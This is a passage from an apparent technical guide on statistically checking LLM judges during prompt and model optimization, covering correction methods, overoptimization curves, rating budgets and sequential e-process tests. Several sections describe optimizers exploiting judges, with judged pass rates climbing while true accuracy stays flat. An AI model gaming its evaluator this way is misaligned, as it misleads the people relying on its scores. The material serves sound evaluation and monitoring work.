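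Rearranging gives (1 − π) / π = (N / n* − 1) / (1 − R²). In Kim's example, the investigator wants the precision that 200 human ratings would give, the judge scores 2,000 outputs, and R² is 0.7. The right side is 9 / 0.3 = 30, so π is 1/31, and people need to rate 65 outputs. If R² is 0.3, the right side is 12.9, π is about 1/13.9, and people need to rate 145 outputs.

Scoring more outputs with the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed, but not below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in the first case and 140 in the second. Chen, Guo and Li reach the same rule of thumb, in which an R² of 0.5 halves the number of ratings.

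R² also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. Chen, Guo and Li show how to calculate it for pass-or-fail verdicts from the raters' pass rate and the judge's error rates. Applied to the three cases used earlier to compare agreement statistics, in which raw agreement is always 85%, their method gives:

| | Early round | Later round, same error rates | Later round, more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
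| Raters' pass rate | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| False-pass rate | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| R² | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Ratings needed to match 200, with 2,000 judge scores | 108 | 139 | 169 |

The saving shrinks even in the middle column, where the judge has not become worse.

An operator who plans every check around the first round's R² will therefore collect too few ratings later. If R² starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.3, the 65 ratings are equivalent to about 92 instead of 200. With a pass rate near 85%, the interval widens from ±5 to ±7 points, just when the operator most needs a precise estimate. Kim warns that a pilot study can overestimate R² and recommends planning with a conservatively low value. For an optimization run, a sensible choice is the judge's R² at the point where the operator would stop the run.

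The saving applies to average quality and to the judge's error in estimating it, but not to the agreement rate, because judge scores on unrated outputs provide little information about whether people would agree with them. The sample sizes needed to detect a fall in agreement therefore stay much the same.

### Putting more ratings where the judge is weak

If the judge predicts human ratings better for some outputs than for others, people can rate more of the outputs it predicts poorly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings without the judge takes at least 94 ratings with it, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A poor split, with 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, takes 195.

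The gain over uniform sampling is modest. In this example, Kim's formula requires 101 ratings for a uniform sample, so the best split saves 7. Across Kim's comparisons, the saving reached 12.9% when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

An optimization run can easily reverse a gain this small. Suppose the run learns to exploit the judge on outputs where the judge used to be reliable, and R² there falls from 0.8 to 0.3. By Kim's formula, the 94 ratings split in the recommended way are then worth 118 ratings without the judge, while 94 spread uniformly are worth 129. If the judge had stayed reliable, the figures would have been about 200 and 187. Unless the R² values differ greatly and come from recent ratings, uniform sampling is the safer choice for estimating average quality.

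### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Another correction uses the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it from a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the earlier formula for the judged pass rate to find the raters' pass rate:

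corrected pass rate = (judged pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

If the judge passes 74.5% of outputs and both error rates are 15%, the corrected pass rate is (0.745 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 85%. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J.

This means the method needs many ratings. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labeled outputs produce an interval narrower than 10 points. But the judged pass rate and the false-pass rate in that example are both 30%, so the corrected pass rate is zero and the negative part of the interval is cut off. If the same judge passes 50% of outputs, their variance formula requires about 700 to 900 labels for a 10-point interval, depending on how the operator divides them between good and bad outputs. Estimating the pass rate from human ratings alone would take about 340.

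For Lee and colleagues' correction to improve on human ratings alone, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right on at least 85.4% of each. Even then, the correction helps only when about half the outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons reached the required accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that even the simple prediction-powered correction has a smaller variance than Lee and colleagues' correction in large samples.

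The method's advantage is that it still works when the mix of outputs changes. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the outputs were good, and varied the share of good outputs in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Only their estimator stayed unbiased throughout. This seems well suited to an optimization run, where quality is supposed to rise, because an operator could measure the judge's error rates once, before the run, and correct every later round without new ratings.

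That plan requires the judge's error rates to stay constant, but an optimizer favors outputs that raise them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style could change the error rates, and suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long answers. This helps only if the operator knows which feature matters, and an optimizer may find one that nobody thought to measure.

Zhou's self-training experiment provides a test of the correction. With the pass rate, false-pass rate and J from before training, the corrected accuracy is (0.716 − 0.651) / 0.313, or 21%, which matches the true accuracy. With the pass rate from after training (93.8%) and the old error rates, it is 92%, although the true accuracy was still about 20%. The 92% is approximate because Zhou reports the error rates from one of three training runs and the later pass rate as an average over all three.

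New error rates would have removed the bias, but the corrected rate would still have been imprecise. After training, the false-pass rate was 90.6% and J was 0.059, so a one-point error in the judged pass rate would shift the corrected rate by 17 points. A random sample of 100 human ratings, without the judge, would have estimated the accuracy to within about 8 points.

Old ratings also make the simple prediction-powered correction inaccurate. Before training, the judge's pass rate was 50.7 points above the true accuracy. Subtracting this gap from the later pass rate gives 43%, more than twice the true accuracy at that point. Any correction therefore needs ratings from the current round.

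A smaller shift can also do harm. In the earlier example, a 10-point rise in the false-pass rate created a false gain of 4 points. If both error rates were 15% before the rise, correcting the scores with those old rates increases the false gain to 5.7 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when one set of labels was used for two models. On biology exam questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge was much worse at assessing its answers (a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38). The raw judge scores put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and the error-rate correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind. A weighted prediction-powered correction with labels from each model's own answers put it 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but overstates the gap.

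On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was within the margin of error. The correction with shared labels still gave one of them a clear lead of 8.9 points. Reusing old labels can therefore be unsafe even when no change in the judge's error rates is detected. The same problem applies to successive candidates in an optimization run, so each candidate needs its own ratings.

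### Guidance for small samples

Arawjo's evalstats package applies prediction-powered corrections to small evaluations, and the accompanying paper gives rules for collecting the ratings. The rules are for ordinary comparisons between conditions, such as prompts or models, but most also apply to a check during a run.

People should rate a random sample of answers from each condition. When all conditions use the same questions, the sampled questions should also be the same. In an optimization run, this means drawing the questions once and having people rate both the current prompt's and the new candidate's answers to them.

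The operator should tune the judge on data outside the rated sample. If someone reads the disagreements in that sample and adjusts the judge's prompt in response, even informally, the judge will fit those items, and the correction will underestimate the judge's errors on other items.

Arawjo also supports the warning against relying on high agreement with real data from 860 essays by English learners, in four topic groups. Six judges from different companies scored each essay, and their average agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. Tests on the judges' scores found a clear difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected test also found none (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of rated essays, the corrected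 test reported a difference in 5% of them. An optimization run that relied on the judges' raw scores could have picked a winner from candidates of equal quality.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per condition, and evalstats doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. The squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4. At that level, a corrected test gained about as much as it would have from 1.5 times as many human ratings. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using, and the operator should analyze the human ratings alone.

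Thirty ratings per candidate prompt make the intervals trustworthy but leave them wide. If the judge scores 960 answers for each of two prompts, and the squared correlation between its scores and the human ratings is 0.4, each set of 30 ratings gives about as much precision as 49 ratings would without the judge. If the two prompts are tested on separate samples of questions, the comparison could reliably detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more from a pass rate of 85%.

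## How often to check, and what the annotation budget allows

An operator can spend a fixed number of human ratings on many small checks or a few large ones. Small checks detect only large drops in the judge's agreement with human raters, and widely spaced checks may reveal a drop long after it began. The right spacing depends on how much the outputs have changed since people last rated them. The number of rounds or hours is a poor measure of that change, because one round may barely change the outputs and the next may change nearly all of them.

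### How quality changes with distance

The most detailed measurements come from the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They scored answers with reward models, which are language models trained on choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Measuring quality throughout each run would have required too many human choices, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

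They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. The researchers measured distance as d = √KL, where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) expresses how much the optimized model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

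best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The score starts at 0, α sets the early rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces the gains. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The formulas also imply how much it costs to stop too late. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks, and the share of the peak gain that remains at any other distance then no longer depends on α or β:

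| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

Overshooting the peak by a quarter loses little of the gain, but going twice as far as the peak can lose all of it. Checks can therefore get further apart as the run goes on. If each check comes at twice the distance of the one before, and the operator returns to the best version checked, the run keeps at least 89% of the peak gain under the best-of-n formula and 94% under the other. This holds wherever the peak falls, provided that the first check comes before it and the checks measure quality exactly. Real checks are inexact, so these figures are upper limits on the share that can be guaranteed.

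Most prompt searches cannot calculate KL, and it would not be comparable between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, but the two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores. The rise in the judge's score since the last check is therefore a practical measure of distance. It stops working near the top of the scale, since a run that already passes 94% of its outputs can keep changing them without raising the judge's score much.

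How quickly distance grows over rounds depends on the method. In the reinforcement-learning runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew at a roughly constant rate, and checks at regular step intervals would have been about equally far apart in distance. In best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives a distance of 1.18 for the best of 10 answers and 3.16 for the best of 60,000, so the first 10 answers cover more than a third of the distance. A prompt search that picks a winner from each batch and starts the next batch from it resembles both, but its steps usually shrink as the rewrites become smaller.

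### What refreshing the scorer adds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to work out what happens if fresh labels periodically retrain the proxy. Suppose that a reinforcement-learning run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a newly trained proxy:

1. With one proxy for the whole run, the gold score is d × (α − β × log d).
2. With k proxies, each stage covers d/k and adds (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)).
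3. Adding up the k stages gives d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

The gain from retraining is therefore β × d × log k. Each doubling of k adds about 0.69 × β × d, so moving from one proxy to two helps as much as moving from eight to sixteen, which takes eight more rounds of labeling.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 5, the formula gives a final gold score of 0.98 with one proxy, 2.71 with two, 4.44 with four and 6.17 with eight. The score for eight proxies is higher than 5, the score the run would reach if β were zero and there were no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure and warn that the result holds only up to some maximum k and that the formula breaks down over very short distances.

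The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that distances add up across stages, but the study tested neither assumption. Retraining also does not reduce the losses in α, including those from selecting on random error. For a given number of stages, equal distances work best. In the example, two stages of 2.5 give 2.71, while stages of 1 and 4 give 2.23.

Checking alone produces none of this gain. A check shows the operator roughly where the run is on the curve, so at best it lets them stop at the peak. In the example, perfect checks would raise the final score from 0.98 to the peak of 1.36, at a distance of 2.72, while replacing the proxy once would raise it to 2.71. Replacement also needs far more data than a check provides. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and a periodic check might collect 100 ratings. Rewriting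 a judge's prompt may take less data than training a new proxy, but the formula doesn't cover that.

Gao and colleagues took the idea of periodic retraining from earlier practice at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and their assistant weekly. They trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new models on the combined data. Because each update came after a full round of optimization, the weekly schedule also tracked how far optimization had moved the assistant.

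The newer comparisons improved the assistant even when the amount of training data was held fixed. In a controlled experiment, one assistant was trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of original and newer ones, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The final reward model still had trouble telling good answers apart, predicting crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original comparisons but 67% of the time on those from the optimized assistants. Even with the weekly updates, its predictions also didn't match crowdworkers' comparisons of successive versions.

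### When to schedule the checks

The simplest schedule is to check the judge every fixed number of rounds. The operator can book raters in advance, and nobody has to decide during the run whether a check is due. But this schedule spends as much of the annotation budget on late rounds as on early ones, although the loops described above often went wrong early.

A schedule with most checks near the start suits such runs better. Checking after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 takes five checks, whereas evenly spaced checks over 16 rounds would take eight to include one at round 2. However, the early-weighted schedule leaves a long stretch without human ratings between rounds 8 and 16. Doubling the number of rounds also only roughly doubles the distance the run has moved from its start, and a late change, such as a provider's update to the judge, can make that approximation very poor.

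Triggered checks can cover that stretch. The simplest trigger is a jump in the judge's score. Collecting human ratings after any 10-point gain would have caught the stock preambles in Wahi's prompt-optimization loop. It would have missed the last round of the essay experiment, where human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. A jump can also be real progress, so it isn't a reason to stop the run.

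Other triggers use more of the information in the judge's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small labeled sample to estimate how judge scores map to quality, and treats that mapping as unreliable when more than 5% of new scores fall outside the sample's range. This check needs no extra data, since the run already has the scores. It suits a judge whose scores rise beyond that range, but it can't work for pass-or-fail verdicts, and it will miss a growing number of outputs at a top score that the sample already included.

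Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimized against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores. An operator could similarly keep a second judge, from another company, out of the optimization and call in human raters when the two judges' scores diverge. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may fail together, as Zhou's panel of judges often did.

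The strictest schedule checks every candidate before the run adopts it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, apply this rule to a search for computer programs in which testing one candidate means running an expensive simulation. They motivate it with a protein-design example, in which a frozen proxy's scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence of the selected proteins fell to about 2.9. Their method works as follows:

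1. A language model writes new candidate programs and also writes the proxy programs that score them cheaply.
2. At fixed intervals, the search sends a promising candidate to the simulation. Only a candidate that the simulation finds valid can become the current best or a parent of later candidates.
3. After each batch of simulation results, the search refits the proxies and rescores the candidates still waiting.
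4. Now and then, an unranked candidate goes straight to the simulation, in case every proxy has misjudged a good one.

Across five engineering tasks, with three runs each, Janus needed 59.1% fewer simulations on average than a search without proxies to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% (40 simulations instead of 48) to 83% (5 instead of 29). Even with every promotion tested, the final improvement was 13% smaller on one task and 34% smaller on another when Liu and colleagues stopped developing new proxies during the search.

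The rule is harder to apply with human raters because people have to rate many answers to establish one prompt's average quality, whereas a simulation returns a program's score directly. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point overstatement of the gain takes about 126 questions. The first promotion would need 252 ratings, and each later one would need 126 if the questions stayed the same, so 600 ratings would cover three promotions. The human ratings would then influence selection, so the operator should also set aside some questions for the final estimate.

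Ratings can also arrive continuously instead of in separate checks. In one simulation, Gao, Hu and colleagues sent about 2,000 of 10,000 items to people. A continuous stream avoids the wait for the next check, but each round contributes only a few ratings.

Annotation speed limits how often the judge can be checked. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students needed several weeks. If an optimization round takes an hour, the run could complete 48 more rounds during a two-day check. The operator must either pause the run or keep every intermediate version so that it can be rolled back.

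### What human ratings cost

Simple labels are cheap. To check a judge for *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each marked 3,600 answers as right or wrong against a known answer. Each earned $75 for about six hours of work, or about 2 cents per label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid £9 an hour through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, and each label on a short TikTok comment cost 8 cents. Comparing two arguments takes longer. To check a judge for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 310 Prolific workers each compared ten pairs, which took them 13.5 minutes on average.

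Discarding unreliable work can double the price of annotation. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers dropped unreliable workers. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100, so they were cheaper per usable example.

Expert prices vary widely. *LexPilot* (2026) hired people with master's degrees in law in China for $15 an hour. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians $4 for an item that took about half an hour. The physicians who wrote and reviewed cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) in Japan earned about 860,000 yen for some 80 hours, or roughly 10,750 yen an hour. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) valued clinicians' time at $100 an hour. At that rate, a single scoring rubric cost $29.50 to write, so the budget should cover new criteria as well as new ratings. *Metric Match*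 cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

The best data on how long expert ratings take come from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers assess model-written legal work. Scoring one document against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, and choosing the better of two took 1.92 minutes. The judgments took 242 hours in total, an average of 4.8 minutes each, even excluding times above 30 minutes. A few slow judgments pull the average above both medians, so an operator should budget by the average.

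Direct comparison was both quicker and more accurate than rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues had a model write each document at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the better version in 66.9% of direct comparisons, while their rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time. But the better versions tended to be longer, and a follow-up experiment suggested that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If a run has produced longer answers because the judge favors them, people comparing answers directly may favor them too. Direct comparisons also don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

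Complex work can make periodic checks impractical. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on realistic professional tasks, each expert comparison took more than an hour. An automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%. To detect a fall in the grader's agreement from 66% to 56% between two checks, each check would need about 370 comparisons, or more than 370 hours of expert time.

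### Dividing a budget of $3,000

Pan and colleagues paid their essay raters $25 an hour and had three people score each essay. If each rating takes four minutes, three ratings of an item take 12 minutes and cost $5, so $3,000 buys 600 items. The table shows three ways to divide those items over a run of 24 rounds. The last two columns give the smallest fall from 85% agreement that a check detects 80% of the time.

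| Checks | Items per check | Rounds between checks | Fall detected against a fixed 85% threshold | Fall detected between two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 2 | 14 points | 24 points |
| 6 | 100 | 4 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 200 | 8 | 7 points | 11 points |

Twelve small checks of 50 ratings each suit failures that are sudden and large. Zhou's reported error rates imply that the judge agreed with the answer key on about 48% of answers before self-training and 27% after the first round. Two checks of 50 would detect that fall about 60% of the time, and two checks of 100 nearly 90% of the time. Any single pair of small checks would miss a 10-point fall about three times in four, but ratings can be pooled across checks. If the fall happened halfway through the run and lasted, there would be 300 ratings from before it and 300 from after, which is enough to detect it by the end.

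Three large checks can detect an 11-point fall, but a failure that starts just after one check goes undetected for eight rounds, and one of the three checks has to serve as the baseline. Neither schedule can detect a 5-point fall between two checks, which takes about 900 ratings at each. An operator who needs that precision must buy more ratings or accept the risk of missing a fall of that size.

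An uneven schedule makes better use of the annotation budget. For example, the operator might label 100 items for a first-round baseline, 60 at each of rounds 2, 4, 8 and 16, and 160 for the final candidate before adopting it. The operator would keep the remaining 100 for a triggered check. Each 60-item check could detect a fall of about 20 points from the baseline, and the final check could detect a fall of about 14.

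Having three people rate each output is expensive. The same $3,000 buys 1,800 ratings, enough to rate 1,800 outputs once or 600 outputs three times. With the earlier split of 60% real differences and 40% rater error, the three-rater design would need about 3,960 ratings to estimate an average as precisely as 1,800 single ratings do. Some outputs still need a second rater, to measure how much people disagree and to recheck rejections. If raters reject 15% of outputs and a second person rechecks each rejection, 1,800 ratings cover about 1,565 outputs.

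At $150 an hour, an item with three raters costs $30, so the budget buys 100 items. That is enough for a 50-item check before the run and another after it, which could detect only a fall of about 24 points or more. With single ratings, the budget would buy 300 items, enough for three checks of 100. When experts cost this much, it makes sense to keep most of the budget for the candidate that the operator is about to adopt. If each comparison takes an hour, the budget buys just 20, too few for any schedule of checks. Losses like those in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* would shrink the original 600 items to about 260.

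*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best split of human labels between correct and incorrect outputs for correcting an overall accuracy figure. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, the best split matches their shares in the round, which a random sample provides anyway. The paper adds that finding a set number of incorrect outputs may take extra human screening. That screening makes sense for studying false passes, but not for estimating average quality.

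### Dividing money between the judge and the raters

More judge scores can also improve a corrected estimate, up to a point. Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for the best balance between cheap scores and expensive labels:

labels / judge scores = √(cost of a judge score / cost of a label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

Calibration variance is the uncertainty from estimating the judge's bias with a limited number of labels. Evaluation variance is the uncertainty from judging a limited number of outputs. The formula uses the per-item value of each. In the worked example, a judge score cost about 0.064 times as much as a label, and the variance ratio was 0.45. The best share of outputs to label was the product of the square roots of these two ratios, 0.25 × 0.67, or 17%. The experiment had labeled only 5%.

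When the budget is split optimally, calibration's share of the total variance equals labels' share of the spending. In the example, calibration caused about 90% of the variance but labels took only about 44% of the spending, so a larger share of the budget should have gone to labels.

Human ratings cost much more than the labels in that example, so the best way to split the budget is different. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that a language model's label costs about a quarter of a cent on a self-hosted model and 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. If each human rating costs $5 and the variance ratio is the same, then under the rule people should rate 1.5% of the judged outputs with the cheap judge and 18% with the expensive one. The cheap judge would take about 3% of the budget. The expensive one would take about 29%, leaving enough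 for people to rate only about 430 of the 600 items. The variance ratio will differ from run to run, so the operator has to estimate it from the first check.

Landesberg and Narayan compared five model configurations on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. By labeling 5% of the outputs, they ranked 99% of the configuration pairs correctly at one fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. For a single configuration, the saving was 8.8-fold, and it fell to 3.5-fold when they labeled 25%. These figures exclude the cost of testing whether the correction still held for each configuration, which they estimated would add 10% to 20% at first.

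However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the study shows how well a cheap model can stand in for a stronger one. Both models came from OpenAI and used the same scoring prompt, and they may share biases that people don't have. The expensive labels also cost only about 16 times as much as the cheap ones. With human raters, the possible saving is larger, but so is the risk that 5% isn't enough.

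The labels also improved the ranking less than the headline suggests. Averaged over all label shares and sample sizes, the judge's raw scores ordered 90.9% of the pairs correctly, and the best corrected version ordered 94.4%. The labels mainly improved the estimates of quality. None of the 95% intervals based on raw scores contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected ones did.

Optimizing against the judge adds a difficulty that was absent from the five configurations. Even without it, a correction learned on one configuration produced a score 31 points too high, on a scale of 100, when applied to another whose instructions told the model to mislead users. In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of correct answers in the labeled sample but kept the test set the same, and the estimates were off by up to 14 points. Optimization is meant to improve outputs,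 so a successful run also changes that share.

They therefore recommend testing the correction on 50 to 200 labels from each new configuration and, if it fails, either replacing it or not reporting quality levels. At that rate, 600 rated items would cover 3 to 12 candidates.

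## Telling a real drop from chance, and stopping the run

If checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a drop that isn't there, a run with six checks has a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one false alarm. With twelve checks, the chance is 46%.

Checks that share a first-round baseline are not independent, because a baseline that is too high by chance makes every later check look worse. If the baseline has as many ratings as each later check, six one-sided comparisons with it produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of healthy runs. False alarms tend to occur in the same runs, so a second alarm is weaker evidence of a real drop than it would be if the checks were independent.

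The error grows further when an operator checks the ratings as they come in. With most standard tests, someone who keeps adding data and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one even if nothing has changed, as *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) quotes a psychologist whose team tested 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect each time, and saw this as a way to save money. An operator who buys 20 more ratings whenever a check looks borderline is doing the same thing.

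*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports the size of this error in simulations of certifying that a model update's rate of unintended changes is below a limit. Recomputing a standard 5% bound after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of updates whose rate was exactly at the limit.

### Splitting the error rate

The simplest way to limit false alarms over repeated checks is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the overall false-alarm rate among them. With six checks and an overall rate of 5%, each check has a rate of 0.83%. The probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% whether or not the checks are independent.

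A stricter significance level requires more ratings. Detecting a fall in agreement from 85% to 75% against a fixed threshold, with 80% power, takes about 91 ratings at the 5% level and about 149 at the 0.83% level. Comparing two checks of equal size with a one-sided test takes about 195 ratings per check at the 5% level and about 330 at the 0.83% level.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that the shares can be any size if the operator writes them down in advance and they add up to no more than the total. An operator who expects an early failure could give the first two checks 1.5% each and the other four 0.5% each. A run with no fixed length could halve the share each time, starting at 2.5%, but the sixth check would get only 0.08%, so only a very large drop would set off an alarm there.

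### Betting against "agreement is unchanged"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that the operator can check after every rating, without deciding in advance how many times to look. It works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with $1 and, before each new human rating, bets that the judge and the rater will disagree. The odds are fair if agreement hasn't changed since the baseline, so the gambler can't expect to profit unless agreement has fallen. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor above or below 1, and the operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate (for example, $20 for a 5% rate).

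Suppose that baseline agreement is 85% and the operator wants to catch a fall to 70%. A suitable bet multiplies the wealth by the ratio of the two probabilities:

- a disagreement multiplies it by 0.30 / 0.15 = 2
- an agreement multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82

If agreement is still 85%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If agreement has risen, the average is below 1. Eleven ratings might go like this:

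| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and rater agree? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Wealth ($) | 0.82 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 2.71 | 5.43 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 7.36 | 14.7 | 12.1 | 24.2 |

The wealth passes $20 at the eleventh rating, after six disagreements, and the operator raises an alarm.

The operator can check the wealth at any time because a fair game stays fair whatever rule the gambler uses to stop. If the wealth reached $20 in more than 5% of runs where nothing had changed, a gambler who quit at $20 would end with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average. That is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1 and never lets the wealth go below zero. This bound, called Ville's inequality, lets the operator add ratings because the evidence looks interesting, or stop because the rating budget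 has run out, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the 1/α threshold ($20 here) is conservative when the data are limited, so the actual false-alarm rate in a run of fixed length is usually below 5%.

The number of ratings needed depends on how well the bet suits the size of the drop. If true agreement has fallen to 70%, the wealth in this example typically reaches $20 after about 42 ratings, roughly as many as a fixed-size test with 80% power needs. If it has fallen only to 80%, the same bet tends to lose money, and the alarm will probably never sound. Smaller bets catch smaller drops, but they need more ratings.

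A sequential test can also stop when the evidence favors "no change". Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 50%, with 5% error rates in both directions. A fixed-size test takes 280 tosses. A test that stops when the wealth reaches 20 or falls to 0.05 takes 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. The saving shrinks if the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the average is 235 tosses.

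Wealth also shrinks while the judge is doing well. After 100 ratings at the baseline rate, the gambler in the example typically has about a fifth of a cent left, and a fall to 70% would then take about 126 ratings to detect instead of 42. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general method for detecting a change that may start at any time. One version starts a new process at every observation and adds up the wealth of all the processes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that with an alarm threshold of A for such a sum, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/A. Under this bound, keeping that chance to 5% over 600 ratings would require a threshold of 12,000, and a fall to 70% would take up to about 130 ratings to detect.

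With only a few checks, it takes fewer ratings to start a new process at each one and split the error rate among them. For six checks, each process has a threshold of 6 / 0.05 = $120, which it typically reaches after about 66 ratings when there is a fall to 70%.

### Separating a changed judge from a changed system

*Who Drifted* uses e-processes to find out why a deployed product's scores are falling. Either the product has become worse or the judge that scores it has become stricter. Li's test of the judge works as follows:

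1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside anchor items with human ratings and has the judge score them all. The average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings is the baseline for each criterion.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals.
3. For each criterion, one e-process bets that the gap has risen and another bets that it has fallen. Each multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × (change in the gap in the direction it bet on). The bet size λ depends only on earlier results, and drops to zero when they give no reason to bet.
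4. The operator raises an alarm when any of these processes reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria. With five criteria and α at 10%, the threshold is 100.

A separate group of e-processes, the system monitor, tests whether the quality of new outputs has fallen. A cheap judge scores every output and a stronger judge scores a sample, with one process for each combination of topic and criterion. A stricter judge can set off this monitor even if the product hasn't changed, so Li's rule waits for a guard window of W further outputs before blaming the product. It then returns one of three verdicts:

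- "none" if neither test raises an alarm
- "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm before the system monitor does, or within the guard window after it
- "system" if the system monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet through the window

Li tested this by replaying stored scores for 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after item 300. Li ran 60 streams per condition.

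The usual practice compares the recent average gap with the baseline after every new observation, using an ordinary z-test at the 5% level. On streams where nothing changed, that test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for the responses and 67% for the summaries. The e-process raised one 3% of the time for both, below its limit of 10%. An older change detector, with a threshold tuned on separate streams, had false alarm rates of 8% and 3%, but it caught a real model update in only 8% of the response streams and 40% of the summary streams.

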